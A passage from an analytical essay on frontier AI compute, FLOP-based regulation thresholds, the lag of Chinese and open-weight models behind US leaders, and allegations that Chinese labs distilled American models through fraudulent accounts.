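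RL cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not affect pretraining loss, which also fell faster for Anthropic's internal models in 2026. Model size probably contributed too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's public data and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR could check all these explanations against Anthropic's figures for RL and training compute, which its readers cannot see. METR's conclusion therefore deserves some weight, but how much depends on how far readers trust evidence that Anthropic removed.

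### Where the rest of a lab's compute goes

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a small fraction of the compute that a leading lab owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had chips equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 a year before that. Anthropic probably had more than a million. These estimates are rough, but the one for OpenAI is based on electrical capacity the company has disclosed, which grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years.

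A million H100s could supply the 69 million GPU-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three days, or 0.8 percent of a year. In practice a lab would use a smaller part of its fleet for longer, for example 32,000 chips for three months. Even ten such runs a year would leave more than 90 percent of the fleet's capacity for other purposes.

This arithmetic fits Epoch AI's finding that labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Until recently, the labs had said little about how they divide their compute. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs publish measures of their compute allocation, the share of research done by AI, and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own compute allocation and warned that the numbers would shift if labs agreed to slow down together.

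The table lists the main uses and whether they count towards the figure for a single model.

| Use of compute | Counted in a model's training compute? | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | No | Methods that later models can share |
| Final pretraining run | Yes | A base model |
| RL on the final model | Yes, in McCandlish's figure | Better reasoning, programming and other skills |
| Writing synthetic data or running a teacher | Depends on the accounting | Training data and signals |
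| Models the lab abandons or keeps internal | No | Knowledge, and sometimes a teacher |
| Serving users | No | Revenue |

A successful method reduces the compute that every later model needs, which gives labs a good reason to put compute into experiments instead of ever larger final runs. Suppose a lab wants to train five models that would take 20 units of compute each, or 100 in all. It uses 30 units on experiments and finds a method with a compute multiplier of 2, so each model takes 10 units instead. The total falls to 80 units, of which experiments take 38 percent. An observer who saw only the final runs would conclude that the lab needs half as much compute, although its total need is four-fifths of what it was.

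The lab could also use the remaining 20 units to train larger models or run more experiments, as Amodei predicts in his reinvestment argument. Total spending suggests that labs do something like this. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. These sums include the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of users, so they don't prove that research needs more compute every year. They do show that small final runs have not led the companies to spend less on compute overall.

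A lab may have enough compute for a larger pretraining run but choose not to do one because smaller models are cheaper to serve.

If labs keep training runs below 10^26 FLOP, the advantage of a large compute budget comes from testing more ideas, generating more data and discarding more models, rather than from larger individual runs. A competitor can match one of these runs with about 3 percent of a million-chip fleet, but matching the research behind it requires either much of the rest of the fleet or access to the research results.

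### Laws that count FLOP

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the United States used 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. Compute thresholds made sense when capabilities grew mainly through larger training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) attributed rising capabilities to ever larger runs, but it already advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

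Anthropic's disclosure undermines the case for relying only on a 10^26 threshold, because some models that advanced the frontier fell below it. How much a law would miss depends on its wording. A law that covers a whole company once it trains one large enough model would still cover Anthropic, if Nesov is right about Fable. A law that applies model by model would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

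The threshold of 10^25 FLOP that McCandlish recommended, and that Anthropic has called for since June 2026, would still have exempted DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Nesov illustrates this with a guess that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the methods of 2026 need only a third of the compute, a lab could now train an equally good model with 10^26. A group trying to evade an international agreement would need fewer chips each year, but in this example it would still need 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, or the same number for 30 times as long.

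Pachocki would instead base limits on pretraining loss, which falls with better methods as well as larger runs. Kaplan considers loss useful for research and as an early warning, but a poor basis for a limit. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Because customers never see the loss, labs could also make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they end pretraining. A lab that reached the limit could continue with more RL on a smaller base model, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. He would track loss together with the capability of finished models and how much AI speeds up research. As with thresholds, Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic would have to obey any limit the labs agreed on.

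Another proposal, from Westover and Sheffield (2026) in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, including the experiments that single-run thresholds miss. They would exclude narrow safety work and some product development, and count doubtful cases as capabilities work so that companies could not escape the limit by relabelling their research. Tadepalli's analysis also supports restricting research compute. To enforce such a limit, regulators would need to inspect how a company uses its chips, which is much harder than asking for one number per model.

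## Whether labs with less compute keep up

In the nearly two years since R1, the best Chinese and openly available models have stayed some months behind the best American ones, sometimes closing in and then dropping back. Labs with less compute have therefore neither caught up with the leaders, as they should have if compute had stopped mattering in January 2025, nor fallen steadily further behind, as they should have if compute decided everything.

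This record is a kind of natural experiment, because US export controls limit Chinese labs' access to chips regardless of how skilled their researchers are. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese labs can also learn from American models, obtain restricted chips, and tune their models for well-known tests. A small gap in capability therefore doesn't show by itself that compute matters little.

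### The gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI), combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's advantage was larger still. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The two lab comparisons cover different kinds of Chinese company. MiniMax and Zhipu are small, while Alibaba, for instance, runs a large cloud business.

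It is less clear whether the gap between American and Chinese compute is growing. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap in total compute had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It saw reasons to expect the gap to widen soon, because American companies were building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and China trailed in making its own chips. In June 2026 CNAS described China's deficit as large and already growing.

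### The gap in capability

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the longest record. For each major release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
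|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

R1 alarmed investors even though it was further behind the frontier than Llama 3.1 405B, which had not alarmed them. R1 was new more for its low cost and price than for its closeness to the frontier.

The lag is also smallest at release and grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then it scored 337 on the index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

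The gap between open and closed models differs slightly from the gap between China and the United States, since Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Amazon's open model, Ergo, is American. Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no export controls, yet Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by about three months. Amazon may have used only a small share of its chips to train Ergo, but the comparison suggests that access to chips isn't enough to keep up.

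Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The gap had been smallest around the release of R1.

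The difference between public and private tests matters because developers can train for the public ones, deliberately or not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. The longer lag on private tests is probably the better guide to how far behind their models are on unfamiliar work.

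Even so, the followers have done better than many people expected. *My bets on open models mid 2026*, 4o4-ai's summary of Lambert's predictions, quotes him as finding it "surprising" that the leaders' margin had not grown, given their advantage in compute. At the median catch-up rate of 16x a year, a tenfold disadvantage in compute should take about ten months to make up, and a 3.5-fold one about five. The lags on private and public tests happen to be close to those two figures. These lags are therefore consistent with compute mattering a good deal, if followers benefit from everything that makes catching up faster than leading.

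### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro stands

K3.1 Pro's results show that the answer depends heavily on the date and the test. When Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a separate measure, its Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. No previous model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top score. A Chinese commentary from DoNews, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported that the gap between the best open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3.

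This lasted only weeks. By 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap opened because the American labs had released stronger models, much as one would expect from Amodei's reinvestment argument.

K3.1 Pro's rank also varies between tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, it scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which judges models by how real users' sessions go, including their complaints, corrections and confirmations that a task is finished. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for IT之家, gives both results. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Agent Arena,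 where the ranking drew on more than 17,500 real sessions with it.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot build larger models

DeepSeek's flagship model got larger after R1. V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3, but it did not close the gap with the leading models. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader matched it with models that were 5 months old by one comparison and 8 to 9 months old by another. The post's author thought this sounded right and had expected V4 to narrow the gap more than it had so far.

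Moonshot has gone further. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3. If Moonshot had pretrained a model of that size on only as much text as V3, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 104 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or 2.8 times V3's training compute. Moonshot then put the model through large-scale RL covering hundreds of kinds of task, as 问舟 reports.

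Both of these labs have used their efficiency to build larger models, even though they are the ones people most often cite as proof that efficiency can replace scale. They apparently expect more scale to help, though they could be mistaken about what they need.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers three possible explanations for how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay within months of them: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps labs with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

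Epoch AI thinks that richer labs are more likely to innovate faster than labs with less compute, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can also pay more for talent. It puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. The biggest innovations, including modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, also came from Google and OpenAI. A shortage of chips can still help a lab innovate, because it pushes the lab towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, whereas a lab whose training runs cost many times more has more to lose from an idea that fails.

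Copying a result is easier than achieving it first, and sometimes a lab only needs to know that the result is possible. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but gave few details. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, using perhaps half the training compute. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard test, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Several labs likewise released their own reasoning models within months of o1.

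Copying takes time, however. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so labs that copy evidently still need to do their own research. Rich labs can copy too, especially from competitors that publish their methods. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

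The third explanation is that followers train on the leaders' outputs. This favours followers because the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI considers it the most compelling of the three explanations. Based on the patchy evidence about distillation described earlier, it guesses, with low confidence, that this shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. It adds that leaders could withhold their best models, and that a follower would still have to do its own RL to reason well across many kinds of task.

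The arrival of reasoning models could have made the whole period unusual. They brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most innovations, and every lab was hurrying to adopt them at once. A lag measured then may be a poor guide to calmer years. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, was already pessimistic about the trend, saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

### Why the source of the followers' progress matters

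If Epoch AI is right about the third route, the followers' low costs support the large-teacher argument, since their models would be cheap partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paid to train the teachers. But if the followers would have done about as well without those teachers, their low costs are evidence that good methods can replace much of the compute.

Either way, the outputs themselves cost little compared with developing the teacher model that produces them. Even at o1's list price, ten billion tokens would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of V3's reported training cost.

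### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
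|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming agents, use of tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

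Lambert estimated that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples at that stage. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible.

Even DeepSeek's small share may have been enough to matter. By the same arithmetic, its 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models. A few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model a great deal. The better reasons to discount DeepSeek's share are that the company already had strong reasoning models of its own and that some of the exchanges were for grading or for avoiding censored topics.

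In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went much further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The advisory's evidence is weakest for the models that started the debate. It lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used "to train their R1 and V3 models". All four came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original versions, though the agencies may have meant later updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much worse the models would have been without it.

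The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. A lab could hardly pretrain a model with trillions of parameters in that time. If the report is true, Moonshot probably used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, not to build the base model.

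AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one difficult answer and use it repeatedly.

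The documents leave little doubt that distillation is common. But the examples concern research projects and smaller models, so they are weaker evidence about flagships such as V4 or Kimi K3. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, concludes from similar papers that distillation has been essential to the rise of Chinese AI, but the papers show only that it was useful and widespread.

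### The replies

Chinese officials have mostly disputed the motives behind the allegations and the way distillation is labeled. In talks in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, as AsiaOne reports, but they made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described an earlier White House memo on the subject as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests. None of these responses addresses how much the outputs contributed.

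An American official told Reuters that the US government regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes the fullest argument against dependence. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he writes that labs use other models' answers mainly to prepare a model for RL. The large gains come during RL, when the model must learn from its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. A lab without access to another model's answers could prepare its own model by repeatedly sampling many answers from it, keeping the correct ones and training on those. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL without any such preparation.

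Millidge also notes that American labs pay experts, through companies such as Scale and Surge, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire their own experts, he argues, but copying from models is "vastly cheaper". He is well placed to know, since Zyphra does the same. He makes a convincing case that Chinese labs could continue without American models, but they would no longer look so cheap if they had to pay thousands of experts instead of free-riding on American labs' work.

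He may also separate RL from distillation too sharply. He counts task variety and grader reliability among the real bottlenecks in RL. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that some of the three labs' traffic was meant to generate tens of thousands of distinct RL tasks. A follower can therefore learn from a leader's model during RL without training on any of that model's answers.

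Lambert's view lies between these positions. He regards access to a rival's model as a substitute for chips, because a lab that can't get more processors can still pay for the rival model's answers. But most of the compute in RL goes to generating attempts by the model being trained, and a rival's model can't supply those. He does not consider distillation crucial to Chinese labs' results in later training. He also warns that training on a teacher model's text sometimes makes the student model worse, so using that text well takes research.

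### Did better defences slow the followers?

The autumn of 2026 was a crude test of whether Chinese labs depended on distilling American models. American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and no Chinese model drew much attention for two months after Kimi K3. According to DoNews, critics took this as proof that Chinese labs had depended on copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as defences improved. When K3.1 Pro came out, DoNews presented it as a rebuttal to the critics.

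The evidence doesn't firmly support either reading. K3.1 Pro came a little over three months after K3, which is not a long gap between major models from one lab. Its gains came largely from further RL, which fits Millidge's account. But Moonshot built it on K3, so it started with anything K3 had learned from Claude, and nobody outside the company knows how well the new defences worked. A model that a Chinese lab had trained entirely after losing access would be much better evidence.

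### What export controls can tell us

The small gap is also used in the debate over export controls. If Chinese labs stay close despite the controls, chips may matter less than US policymakers thought. Anthropic, which has a stake here too, argues instead that limited compute does hold Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models.

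The evidence tends to support Anthropic's main point, though. The controls have never cut off Chinese labs' compute completely. CNAS lists smuggled chips, foreign hardware used remotely and Chinese-made chips as ways around them, alongside espionage and distillation. The record therefore shows how labs perform with less compute, but not how they would perform with hardly any. In mid-November the United States announced further restrictions on chips. If those hold and the lag grows over the next year or two, compute will be a likely reason, though better defences against distillation could also widen the lag.

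### If the leaders slowed down

The followers' dependence would matter most if the leading labs decided to slow down, which several of their chief executives called for in 2026 for safety reasons. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should then ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown, rather than how large it is today. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

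Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its real lead is in compute. He estimates that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, because research does not divide neatly among more machines, so a lab with 3.5 times as much compute advances only about 1.9 times as fast. An American lab could cut its research compute by about 70 percent, to its Chinese counterpart's level, and still advance as fast as that lab if its models and methods were equally good. But he calls the American lead in AI itself illusory if China can distil the models or steal their weights and methods.

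Suppose the leading labs are six months ahead and stop improving. A follower that kept up its present pace would catch up in six months. If half of its progress came from American sources and it lost access to them when the leaders stopped, it would need a year.

Even if the leading American labs paused, a follower could keep distilling their stronger models until the gap had nearly closed, provided it still had access to them. To prevent that, the leaders would have to restrict access as well as slow down. Once the follower had caught up, it would have little left to learn from the paused models, and its pace would depend mainly on its own researchers and chips. This stage has not occurred in the years since R1, because the leaders have never stopped improving their models for long enough.
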